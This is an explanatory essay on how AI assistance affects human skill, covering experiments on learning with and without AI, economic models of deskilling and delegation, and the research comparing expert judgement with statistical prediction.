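In the first experiment, adults worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, some had an AI assistant preloaded with the solutions, so they could just type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People who had started with the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

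Some of that gap probably came from how the researchers excluded people. They dropped anyone who couldn't solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but a person with the assistant could pass this test without knowing any arithmetic. As a result they dropped 43 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI, which left more people who were weak at arithmetic in the AI group. Liu and colleagues pointed this out and ran the experiment again, testing everybody without help at the start. The gap shrank, with people who had lost the assistant solving 71% of the problems and those who had worked alone solving 77%. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could be chance. In a third experiment, which used reading questions, people who had lost the assistant solved 76% and skipped 8%, while those who had worked alone solved 89% and skipped 1%.

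This is good evidence that people do worse immediately after losing an AI assistant, but it isn't very good evidence of never-skilling. The participants had already learned fractions at school, and five practice questions are too few to teach anyone to read. It seems more likely that they had briefly lost the habit of making an effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people are used to getting an answer in seconds, working alone feels harder. The participants' pay also didn't depend on their answers, so they could skip problems and finish sooner without losing money. A trainee with an exam to pass has more reason to keep going.

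In the second experiment, people with the assistant also reported how they had used it. The 61% who had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had mostly asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by people who had never had AI. The hints may not explain the difference, because the people who asked for them may have been unusual to begin with. The 37 people who had the assistant but reported not using it solved 89%, even though they had practised under much the same conditions as the people without AI, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start. The groups hadn't differed clearly on the first test, but that test had only three easy problems.

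Everyone took the final test within minutes of losing the assistant. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours, let alone days, or whether it would build up in someone who used AI every day.

### Answers and hints in a Turkish school

To compare hints with answers properly, researchers have to assign students to one or the other. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the experiment ran in autumn 2023 over four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. Some students practised with their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used material from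 teachers and gave hints instead of answers. All the students then took an exam without help.

An early abstract of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that GPT Base raised students' practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such trials, reports that the GPT Base group scored 0.19 standard deviations below the textbook group on the exam and the GPT Tutor group 0.01 below. A drop of 0.19 standard deviations would move a student in the middle of a class of 100 down about eight places.

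Students who used GPT Tutor did more than twice as well in practice as students with only a textbook, but no better in the exam. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns against taking this result as evidence that a well-designed tutor improves learning, as people sometimes do. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have thought both programs worked well.

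GPT Tutor gave hints rather than answers, but it also had the teachers' material, so its students may have done better partly because its help was more accurate or closer to the lesson. The exam came soon after practice, so the experiment can't show whether students who had used GPT Base were still behind at the end of the year.

### When people learn more with AI

Two of the researchers on the Turkish study, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, also took part in a much larger trial that found the opposite. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, followed 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and mathematics courses, over three semesters. Teachers designed whatever AI help they thought would suit their own classes, with technical support from the researchers. Some built tutors that set practice questions, others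 built coaches that answered a question with another question, and a few had students interview simulated clients.

The researchers randomly chose which classes would get AI at once and which would wait a term. They compared how much each group's exam scores had changed from earlier years. Students typically took the exams on paper, with a supervisor in the room and no AI. Scores improved by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes with AI (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), which would move a median student to about the 63rd percentile.

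This is the best evidence that people can learn more with AI and keep what they learned when the AI is taken away, at least until an exam. It also covers whole terms, which the other experiments don't. But the interval is wide enough that the true effect could be quite small. The teachers knew whether they were using AI, and many of them built tools to help students prepare for exams, so some of the gain may be skill at that particular exam. Li and colleagues also can't say which of the many designs worked. They found no improvement in how engaged or satisfied students were.

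Smaller studies have had similar results. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* describes a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which physics undergraduates learned more, at least immediately, from a carefully designed AI tutor than from a class built around active exercises. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those given mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given none. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 participants practised responding to people with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a very large effect for a teaching method.

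The results may conflict because the AI took over different parts of the work in each study. In the empathy trial, people wrote the replies and the AI commented on them. Most of the university teachers made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing the answer, whereas GPT Base would simply do the exercise. The Norwegian trainees also still had to steer the instrument and search the bowel wall themselves, and they did no worse once they lost the program.

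But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that this remains a guess. The trials randomly assigned people to different tools but mostly didn't observe how much of the thinking each person did. With the same tool, a student can use a hint to solve a problem or keep asking for hints until the last one gives the answer away.

### Surgical trainees and the robot

Trainees in hospitals and firms mostly learn by helping with real work, which they can do only when somebody needs their help. Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new technology, showed what happens when nobody needs it. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), he observed surgery at five hospitals over two years and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

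In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs another pair of hands. A trainee starts by holding things out of the way and does more of the operation as she improves. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the instruments from a console and can do almost everything alone. Letting the trainee take over makes the operation slower and riskier, and the surgeon no longer has a practical reason to do it, so trainees have spent much of their time watching.

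Beane found that only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot, and they did so partly by breaking the rules. They specialised in robotic work early at the expense of their general training, rehearsed with videos and simulators, and looked for chances to operate near the limit of their ability with less supervision than the hospital required. Trainees who followed the hospitals' official training programme mostly didn't learn.

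Trainees lost practice because experts no longer needed their help, even though the surgical robot makes no decisions and has no surgical skill. The same could happen with any tool that lets an expert work alone. For example, a senior lawyer who can get a first draft from a language model doesn't need a junior to write it, even if the draft is no better than the junior's. The study is based on observation and interviews, so it explains how trainees lose practice better than it measures how much less skill they end up with.

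### Fewer first jobs

A trainee who watches too much is still better placed than one who isn't hired. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall. Rousse and Scapini cite earlier research that found a similar pattern, with firms hiring fewer juniors while senior jobs held up.

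Economists dispute whether AI is the cause. American interest rates began rising in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies, which employ many of the exposed workers, had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already tried to account for this in 2025 by controlling for anything that affected a whole firm at once, and they still found a gap, so interest rates are unlikely to explain all of it. But a firm short of money may cut trainee programmers before anyone else, with or without AI.

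People who aren't hired lose much the same chance to learn whatever the cause, but the cause matters a great deal for later hiring. If the problem is interest rates, hiring should recover, and the professions will have only a few years with fewer beginners. If firms have found that a senior employee with AI can do without a junior, each later group of beginners will be small too. The employment figures also don't measure skill. Even if hiring stays low, 19% fewer beginners needn't mean 19% fewer experts, because not every beginner becomes an expert and those who are hired might get more attention.

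### Whether supervising AI can teach judgement

Rousse and Scapini propose what they call AI-calibrated apprenticeship in response to the loss of junior jobs. A novice accountant would do some reconciliations by hand. For the rest, she would compare the AI's output with known examples, look for its mistakes and explain them, and an experienced accountant would tell her why a given result was good enough or not. They want firms to protect junior roles for this training, give juniors limited assignments that still have real consequences, and keep shared collections of cases the AI got wrong.

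The mentor is essential to the proposal. Rousse and Scapini think AI can provide more examples and simulate situations but can't teach someone which projects are worth doing or how to make amends for a mistake. In the Dreyfuses' five-stage account, a novice also has to live with the results of her choices, which is presumably why the assignments must have consequences. However, mentors cost money, which a firm may not recover if the trainee leaves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) traces this point to the economist Gary Becker.

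Rousse and Scapini illustrate their view with Maya, an accountant at a restaurant chain whose managers gave her three months to build a revenue analysis system in software she had never used. At first she pasted in ChatGPT's code and nothing worked. She did better once she began asking it what steps to take and checking its results against her own spreadsheets. She noticed when it gave her totals for the whole year instead of the days she had asked for.

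Maya's story is encouraging, but she was not a beginner. She noticed the error because she had spent 15 years doing restaurant accounts, and she learned to supervise AI using judgement she already had. A 22-year-old in the same job might have sent the report to her manager without noticing the error. Rousse and Scapini say that Maya's path is for people who already know their field and that novices need a different one, but they have no trial of the path they propose for novices.

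A trainee might still learn by checking a machine's work. She can check far more cases in a week than she could complete by hand, so she may meet rare ones sooner. The person checking can also learn from the machine's output. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors in British classrooms checked messages that an AI had drafted for pupils and approved the vast majority without changes. The researchers thought the tutors might have picked up teaching ideas from the drafts and used them in sessions without the AI, but they didn't measure this, and the tutors, like Maya, already knew the job.

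Checking work that is mostly correct gives a trainee few mistakes to learn from. Suppose a program gets 20 reconciliations in 1,000 wrong. A trainee who checks all 1,000 and catches half of the errors has ten mistakes to learn from, and she won't know about the other ten unless somebody tells her. A trainee who does 100 by hand might make 30 mistakes, and her supervisor can go through each of them with her. The second trainee gets three times as many corrections from a tenth as many cases. As the program improves, the first trainee learns even less because there are fewer errors to catch.

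The shared collection of failures is a sensible response, because a mentor can give the trainee 50 bad cases in an afternoon. But someone must first recognise the cases as bad, and a trainee who has seen mostly failures may become suspicious of everything. The collection also goes out of date, because next year's program will make different mistakes. A trainee who has memorised this year's mistakes may miss the new ones, but one who understands restaurant accounts can still spot an error such as a year's revenue recorded for a single Tuesday.

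## Why firms let skill run down

The firm whose accountants forgot how to manage fixed assets had used software that saved them time every month for over ten years. The loss of skill became a problem only when the firm removed the software. A manager who had seen the loss coming might still have let it happen, because keeping the accountants in practice would have taken up some of their time every month.

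Caosun and Aral (2026) model this choice mathematically in *The Augmentation Trap*. In their model, someone decides how much of a worker's job to hand to an AI tool, and may hand over much of the job even though they know exactly how much skill the worker will lose.

### A worked example

Let S be the worker's skill, measured by what she would produce alone, and u the share of the work she delegates. Her output is

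p = (1 − u)S + (a + bS − gu)u.

The first term is the work she does herself, and the second is the work she delegates. The number a is what the tool contributes no matter who uses it, and b is how much her own skill improves the delegated work, for example because she notices bad results. The number g is how quickly delegation becomes less productive as she does more of it.

Her skill changes with practice. If M is the most skill she could ever have, S drifts towards M(1 − u) at a rate k:

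dS/dt = k[M(1 − u) − S].

If she delegates nothing she approaches her full potential, and if she delegates everything her skill goes to zero.

As an illustration, let M = 1, a = 1, b = 0.4 and g = 0.4. (I chose these numbers for simplicity, and they don't describe a real job.) A fully skilled worker produces 1 without the tool. If she wants the highest output today, she should delegate

u = (1 − 0.6S)/0.8,

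which is half of her work when S = 1. Her output rises to 1.1. But her skill now starts to fall, and the formula tells her to delegate more as it does. Caosun and Aral set k to 0.3 a year in many of their own illustrations, and with that rate she goes through the following stages:

| Year | Skill | Share delegated | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 61% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 80% | 0.85 |
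| 5 | 0.37 | 97% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 100% | 0.63 |
| Eventually | 0 | 100% | 0.60 |

After a year her output is back to what it was before the tool arrived, and eventually she produces 40% less than that. Yet on any given day, delegating helps her. In year 3 she produces 0.85 with the tool and would produce only 0.60 without it, so she could honestly tell her manager that the tool is worth having.

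Lost skill recovers slowly. If she gives up the tool when her skill has reached zero, and skill returns at the same rate of 0.3, she needs about three years of practice to produce 0.6 again.

This process reinforces itself because b is low. When b is below 1, skill matters less in delegated work than in unaided work, so people with less skill have more reason to delegate. Caosun and Aral show that when b is above 1, more skilled workers delegate more. A worker who loses skill then delegates less and recovers some of it, so the process corrects itself.

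### How far ahead the decision-maker looks

The worker in the table cares only about today. Caosun and Aral's decision-maker looks ahead but counts output t years from now at e^(−dt) of its value, where d is the discount rate. They treat 1/d as a planning horizon, so a manager who expects to stay three years has d = 0.33.

To see what this changes, suppose the fully skilled worker must pick one share u and keep to it. Her average output, with later years discounted, is then

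1 + (0.4 − r)u − (0.4 − 0.6r)u², where r = k/(k + d).

If she ignores the future, r is 0 and she delegates half, as before. With a horizon of one year, she delegates about 32%. Her output first rises to 1.09, then settles at 0.83, but she gives the early gains more weight, so her discounted average is 1.03 and she is satisfied with the result. Caosun and Aral call this outcome "steady-state loss". With any horizon longer than about 2.2 years, she delegates nothing.

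The worker usually doesn't decide alone whether to delegate. Suppose a beginner with no skill could either delegate everything and always produce 0.6, or practise without the tool. Her manager plans three years ahead and values practice at a discounted average of 0.47, so he prefers delegation. The beginner plans a ten-year career and values practice at 0.75, so she would rather practise. If her pay follows her output, his decision leaves her worse off than if the tool didn't exist, an outcome Caosun and Aral call the "augmentation trap". A worker who chooses for herself can't fall into it, because she can refuse the tool.

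A firm and its worker can also disagree when they look equally far ahead. A software engineer in a city with many employers needs her skill to change jobs, and she may enjoy using it on her own projects. Her firm gains nothing from either, so it will want her to delegate more than she would like.

Managers who know about the problem therefore won't necessarily stop it. In a Boston Consulting Group survey cited by Singh and colleagues, about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling. That is only their impression, but it suggests that many firms are losing skill even though their leaders know about it.

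### When the tool is good enough

Delegating everything is sometimes right. A worker with no skill who delegates all her work produces a − g. If this is more than M, the tool alone does better than she ever could. If a were 1.5 in the example, she would produce 1.1 indefinitely with no skill. Caosun and Aral suggest data entry and routine letters as jobs of this kind, and there is little reason to regret losing the skill of filling in address fields.

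Their other examples are also guesses. They say that in the long run AI makes people in entry-level financial analysis worse off and experienced doctors with diagnostic AI better off, but they didn't estimate a, b or g for any job. They say nobody can observe a or b directly. A firm can look for clues, such as whether its experienced staff use the tool more than its juniors do, which would suggest a high b.

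The value of k is also uncertain. At 0.3 a year, even a doctor who delegated everything would lose only about 7% of her skill in three months. That is far less than the drop in Poland, so either k is much higher in endoscopy or lack of practice doesn't fully explain the drop.

Caosun and Aral's model assumes that using AI never builds skill. This holds for a pupil who copies answers, but the classes in the trial at 19 universities learned more with AI than without it. Caosun and Aral acknowledge this limit and say their results apply where AI replaces thinking.

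The model also has no term for machine breakdowns. If the tool that lets an unskilled worker produce 1.1 is out of action a tenth of the time, and she produces nothing while it is down, her average output is 0.99, slightly less than a skilled worker produces without a tool. A firm with such a tool has to decide how much skill to keep in reserve.

### Paying for skill that can leave

Suppose a tool works on 95% of days. On the other days, a well-practised worker would produce 80% of normal output and an out-of-practice one 20%. The skill is worth 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 of a normal day's output on average, so the firm should give up as much as 3% of normal output to preserve it. If the tool improves to 99%, the figure drops to 0.6%. A firm that follows this reasoning will let skill run down as its tools get better. It will be right to do so if a failure does no harm beyond the lost output, but in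 a hospital a failure may do much more.

The firm may not get even that 3% back. For example, a bank might keep an analyst in practice by having her value some companies without AI. The slower work might cost the bank $10,000 and make her skill worth an extra $15,000 over the next few years to any bank that employs her. Her employer would then have to pay her the extra $15,000 or lose her to a rival that will, so it wouldn't recover its $10,000 either way.

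Gary Becker made this argument in 1962 about general training, his term for training equally useful to other employers. He concluded that trainees, not firms, would bear "the cost as well as the return". The argument is different for skill useful only in one firm, such as knowing how the bank's own old software behaves. No rival will pay for that skill, so the bank and the analyst can share the cost and the benefit.

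Becker's argument alone doesn't show that too little training takes place. The analyst gains $15,000 from training that costs $10,000, so she should be willing to take a pay cut to get it. Skill runs down only if something prevents this deal. She may not be able to afford the cut, or the bank may have fixed salary bands.

Singh and colleagues assume that pay is standardised in this way, and their result is less gloomy. In their model, a firm uses an AI that outperforms its workers but sometimes fails, and decides how much of the work to route through them. Routing more work through them lowers output now but builds skill for later. If workers can't leave, the firm wants skill only as a fallback. It gives the most practice to its weakest workers, who have the most to learn and are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level.

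When workers can leave, firms that can't outbid each other on pay can compete by offering jobs that build skill. This appeals most to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, because extra skill is worth the most to them in the labour market. A firm may therefore shift practice from its weakest workers to its strongest. Whether it provides more practice overall depends on how strongly workers respond to the chance to learn. Singh and colleagues prove that if the response is weak, the firm provides less practice than it would if workers couldn't leave, as Becker's argument implies, but if the response is strong, it may provide more. Two initially identical firms can also diverge, with one building skill and the other hiring from the resulting pool of skilled workers.

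The most important assumption is therefore that workers choose jobs for the skill they build. Singh and colleagues support it with surveys in which people say that learning affects whether they take or leave a job. But people who value learning may not know how much of the work a prospective employer gives to AI, and even if they do, they may not turn down an offer because of it.

### Why going back may be hard

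Firms and workers also copy each other. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population of people who work either with or without AI. Those without AI earn according to their skill, which grows with practice towards a maximum of 1. Those with AI all earn the same amount, and their skill fades. From time to time, each person looks at someone else's choice and is more likely to copy it if that person earns more.

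A population of experts takes up AI only when AI-assisted work earns more than 1. With Lambiotte's standard settings, a population of AI users gives it up only when it earns less than 0.32. Someone who copies a successful expert adopts the expert's way of working but starts with almost no skill, and will probably go back to AI before she has improved enough for anyone to copy her. Between 0.32 and 1, a population therefore keeps whichever way of working it already has.

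A temporary advantage can have permanent effects. In one set of simulations, where people occasionally tried something at random, Lambiotte raised the earnings with AI from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then returned them to 0.6. None of the 20 simulated populations stayed with AI after a boom of 15 units of time, but all of them did after one of 17, even though AI-assisted work then earned them much less than they had earned as experts. If people reconsider how they work about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months.

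The four months is not a literal estimate, because it depends on people gaining or losing most of a skill within a couple of months. That may be true of using a piece of software but not of radiology. If skill fades over years, as Caosun and Aral assume, the boom has to last much longer. However, whether people can go back at all depends on how fast they relearn. Doubling that speed raises the threshold for returning from 0.32 to 0.49, while changing the speed of forgetting does not affect it.

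The people in this model are also short-sighted, because they look at what others earn and not at what they themselves would earn after switching. A firm can do better by planning a year of retraining and budgeting for the loss. Lambiotte also shows that if AI-assisted work loses enough of its value when everybody produces it, the trap disappears, and some people work with AI while others work without it. He didn't fit the model to data, so it explains how a profession could get stuck but is not evidence that any has.

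### A falling average

A firm that carefully measures how much its AI helps may still miss the loss of skill. Suppose it has 100 workers. The 50 skilled workers handle 10 cases a day and the other 50 handle 4, for an average of 7. An AI assistant helps everyone handle one more case a day, which raises the average to 8. But people make less effort when they use the assistant, and they need that effort to become skilled. Some years later, only 20 of the 100 are skilled. They handle 11 cases a day and the others handle 5, for an average of 6.2.

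The assistant still helps every worker in this firm. Researchers who compared people of equal skill with and without it would correctly find a gain of one case a day. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) prove in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* that average productivity can fall in this way, and they compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data.

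Whether the firm ends up worse off depends on how far skill falls relative to the direct gain from the assistant. In my example, it ends up worse off only if fewer than a third of its workers remain skilled. Aouad and colleagues state a general condition for when this happens. Researchers can measure the direct gain fairly easily, as they did with the customer support agents. Measuring the change in skill would require following a workforce for years and repeatedly testing people without the assistant.

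Aouad and colleagues also show that a better AI can lower output without anyone losing skill. If a tool works nine times in ten, workers might check it fairly carefully and produce 10 when it works and 7 when it fails, for an average of 9.7. If a new version fails just as often but does better work when it succeeds, they might check it less carefully and produce 10.2 when it works and 4 when it fails, which lowers the average to 9.58. This assumes that people choose their effort before they know whether the tool has failed, which seems realistic for anyone who signs drafts all day. It also assumes that the lost effort lowers output more than the better tool raises it, which won't be true of every job.

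### When automation raises the skill a job needs

These models all treat a job as one task and a worker as having one skill. Real jobs contain many tasks, and it matters which of them a machine takes over. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two American occupations that computers seemed likely to affect in much the same way. Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Over the same period, inventory clerks' pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

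Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that computers left in each job. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, leaving them with problems that take training to solve. Fewer people could do this work, so it paid better. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder parts, such as working out prices, and left counting and stacking. Nearly anyone could do that, so more people took up the work and wages fell.

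They tested this on 303 occupations. To measure expertise without relying on anyone's opinion of a job, they counted a task as more expert if its official description used rare words specific to a particular field. They then identified the tasks each occupation had lost or gained since 1977. In a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson report that when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%. Employment tended to move in the opposite direction.

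This is much better evidence than there is for the other models, and it counts against the idea that automation generally removes skill from jobs. It also suggests that delegation will be harmless when it leaves more time to practice what the job still requires, as when a radiologist hands over her paperwork and spends the time on difficult scans. Caosun and Aral's model can't represent this, because in it delegating any task reduces the same skill.

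But Autor and Thompson measured what jobs require, not what people can do. An accounting clerk's job may demand more expertise than it did in 1980 even if the clerk can no longer do the bookkeeping. Their model treats this loss of skill as harmless by assuming that once a machine takes over a task, nobody needs the expertise for it again. The accountants who had to manage fixed assets by hand are a counterexample. The assumption is reasonable for arithmetic, since calculators seldom fail and are easy to replace, but less reasonable for a program that reads medical scans, whose readings a doctor is supposed to check.

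The number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because firms need only so much bookkeeping, and software let fewer clerks do all of it. Autor and Thompson exclude this possibility by assumption in their model, though they admit it is plausible.

Caosun and Aral's account also leaves open where experts will come from if beginners learned by doing the easy tasks. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends their model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In this version, AI first takes over work that people have already written down, which is mostly junior work, so the firm needs fewer juniors. Later it learns more of the seniors' work, and the firm gives that work to juniors with AI because they cost about a third as much as seniors. Juniors can become seniors only by practising on tasks that the AI doesn't cover, and there are fewer of those every year.

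In Catrinescu's main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it no longer has as many seniors as it needs. The loss is 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. These dates deserve little confidence, because she had to assume how quickly firms adopt AI, and she says nobody has measured how fast AI absorbs experts' unwritten knowledge. But the delay doesn't depend on the exact dates. Training a senior takes years, so a firm that stops training them can go on for years with the ones it has, and its accounts will look better in the meantime because it spends less on training.

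## Whether human judgement improves on the machine's decision

A firm that lets its staff lose a skill makes less accurate decisions only if skilled people would decide better than the machine or could correct its errors. Defenders of human judgement in high-stakes work often assume this. Psychologists began testing the assumption decades before expert systems existed, and the experts mostly did badly.

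### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 prisoners released on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each one, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted how the prisoners would do. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

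This was probably the first comparison of its kind, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. They also describe a 1943 study in which counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. The counsellors interviewed each student and had an eight-page form and many test results. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's high-school grades did about as well as the counsellors for women and better than them for men.

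The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person forms an opinion from the evidence. In statistical prediction, a fixed procedure combines the evidence, so the same facts always lead to the same answer. Grove and Meehl judged that the fixed procedure did at least as well as the person in every study.

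William Grove later led an analysis of 136 studies, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. He and his colleagues counted one method as better only if its lead was at least about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that measure the formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the two were roughly tied in 64. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never had less. The eight studies in which the experts did better had nothing obvious in common, so they didn't point to a field in which experts could be relied on to beat a formula. How experienced the experts were made little difference.

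Almost half of these studies were ties, so the result is less decisive than people sometimes suggest. Grove and Meehl award the ties to the formula because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Cost is a fair tiebreaker if the conference's only purpose is prediction.

Clinicians often objected that statistics describe groups, whereas a clinician deals with a unique person. Grove and Meehl reply with a story about a mad dictator who makes a prisoner play Russian roulette but lets him choose between two revolvers. One has a single bullet and the other has five. The prisoner would be a fool to say that the odds don't apply to him because he will play only once.

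Formulas do well partly because people are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes an experiment by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements, then tested both the clinician and the equation on new cases. Each equation contained only the clinician's habits, applied the same way every time, yet it was almost always more accurate than the clinician.

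Goldberg's result is a problem for the Dreyfuses, who argued that a program built from an expert's rules would be competent at best. Goldberg inferred the clinicians' rules from their diagnoses instead of asking for them, and the resulting model, though crude, was more accurate than the clinicians. But few of these clinicians would have counted as experts on the Dreyfuses' account, since a person who diagnoses patients from test profiles may never learn which diagnoses were right.

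Doctors have done better than psychologists in some of the later comparisons. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that simple rules for diagnosing disease were rarely superior to a doctor's judgement. There was usually a trade-off between missing fewer sick patients and correctly clearing more healthy ones, and no rule both missed fewer sick patients and cleared more people than the doctors did. Even in mental health, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies, found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. Meehl seems to have been right that formulas are seldom less accurate than human judgement, but their advantage is often small.

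### Judges and bail

Modern programs use far more data than Burgess did, and researchers have tested one against American judges, who decide after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) point out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that this decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released.

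Such predictions are difficult to score because nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got round this by using differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80 of a similar 100. An algorithm can rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk and choose the riskiest ten to jail. The lenient judge released the other 80, so the researchers know which of them committed crimes and can compare them with the 80 the stricter judge released.

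In the researchers' simulations, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. These gains are large, but they are upper figures from a simulation, and no court had let the algorithm decide. A judge may also have aims that the simulation leaves out, so she isn't necessarily making a mistake if she releases a slightly riskier defendant because only he can look after his children.

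### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for letting a person overrule a formula. In his example, an equation predicts a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg. The equation doesn't account for broken legs, because hardly anyone in the data had one, but any sensible person would now predict that he will stay at home.

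The broken-leg example works because the fact is missing from the formula and its effect is obvious. Real cases seldom meet both conditions. A judge may notice that a defendant looks ashamed, which the algorithm has no record of, but it is not obvious that people who look ashamed commit fewer crimes. If she overrides the algorithm because of his expression, she may replace a good prediction with a bad one. A program that can read a whole medical file also leaves fewer facts for a person to add, since the file probably already mentions a broken leg.

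Clinicians often told Meehl that they didn't need to choose between the methods because they used both. Grove and Meehl answer that this is impossible when the methods disagree. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school can't both admit him and reject him. But a formula can take a person's impressions as an input. A nurse may write that a patient seems "withdrawn", and an equation can give that word a weight. This leaves people to notice things, which they do well, and uses the formula to combine what they notice. It doesn't help with rare events like the broken leg, because nobody can work out a weight in advance for something that has hardly ever happened.

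### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to the question from opposite sides. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and an interview. He felt sure he could tell how each would perform in combat. The officer school's results showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt certain after he learned this. He called this feeling the "illusion of validity".

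Klein studied people whose intuitions were good. Commanders of firefighting crews told him that they rarely compared options. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. He and Kahneman also describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot babies with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and found a set of signs. Some weren't in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

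The two men expected to disagree but ended up agreeing on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had a proper chance to learn them through long practice with quick and clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance. A good poker player can lose any particular hand, but the better moves still win more often. Nobody can develop a skilled intuition for the future price of a single stock, because there are hardly any reliable cues to learn. Kahneman had also discovered that an expert's confidence in an intuition is no guide to whether it can be trusted.

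These conditions explain much of the older evidence. A parole board waits years to find out whether a prisoner offends again, if it finds out at all. A recruiter never sees how the people she rejected would have done. A radiologist is in between. Tumours look different from healthy tissue, but a cancer she misses may be found a year later at another hospital.

These are almost the same conditions in which a computer should do well, since training a network requires regular surroundings and many cases with known outcomes. Passing Kahneman and Klein's test therefore shows that an expert is worth listening to, but not that she is better than a machine. She is most likely to be better where she gets feedback that is never recorded. A fire commander, for example, hears and feels things in a burning building that no database contains. Even this advantage can shrink, because the researchers turned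 what they had learned from the nurses into a training programme, and a hospital could give the same signs to a computer.

### The arithmetic of overriding

A tool that answers yes-or-no questions is right in 92 of 100 cases, and a reviewer reverses 10 of its answers. If k of those ten were errors, she fixes k cases and spoils 10 − k. The number of right answers is then

92 + k − (10 − k) = 82 + 2k.

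She improves the result only if more than five of the ten answers she reverses are errors. At best she reverses all eight errors and two correct answers, which leaves 98 right. If she chooses the ten at random, fewer than one of them will be an error on average (10 × 0.08 = 0.8), and about 84 answers will be right. The more accurate the tool, the harder it is to beat random choice by enough to improve the result, because more of the answers she could reverse are correct.

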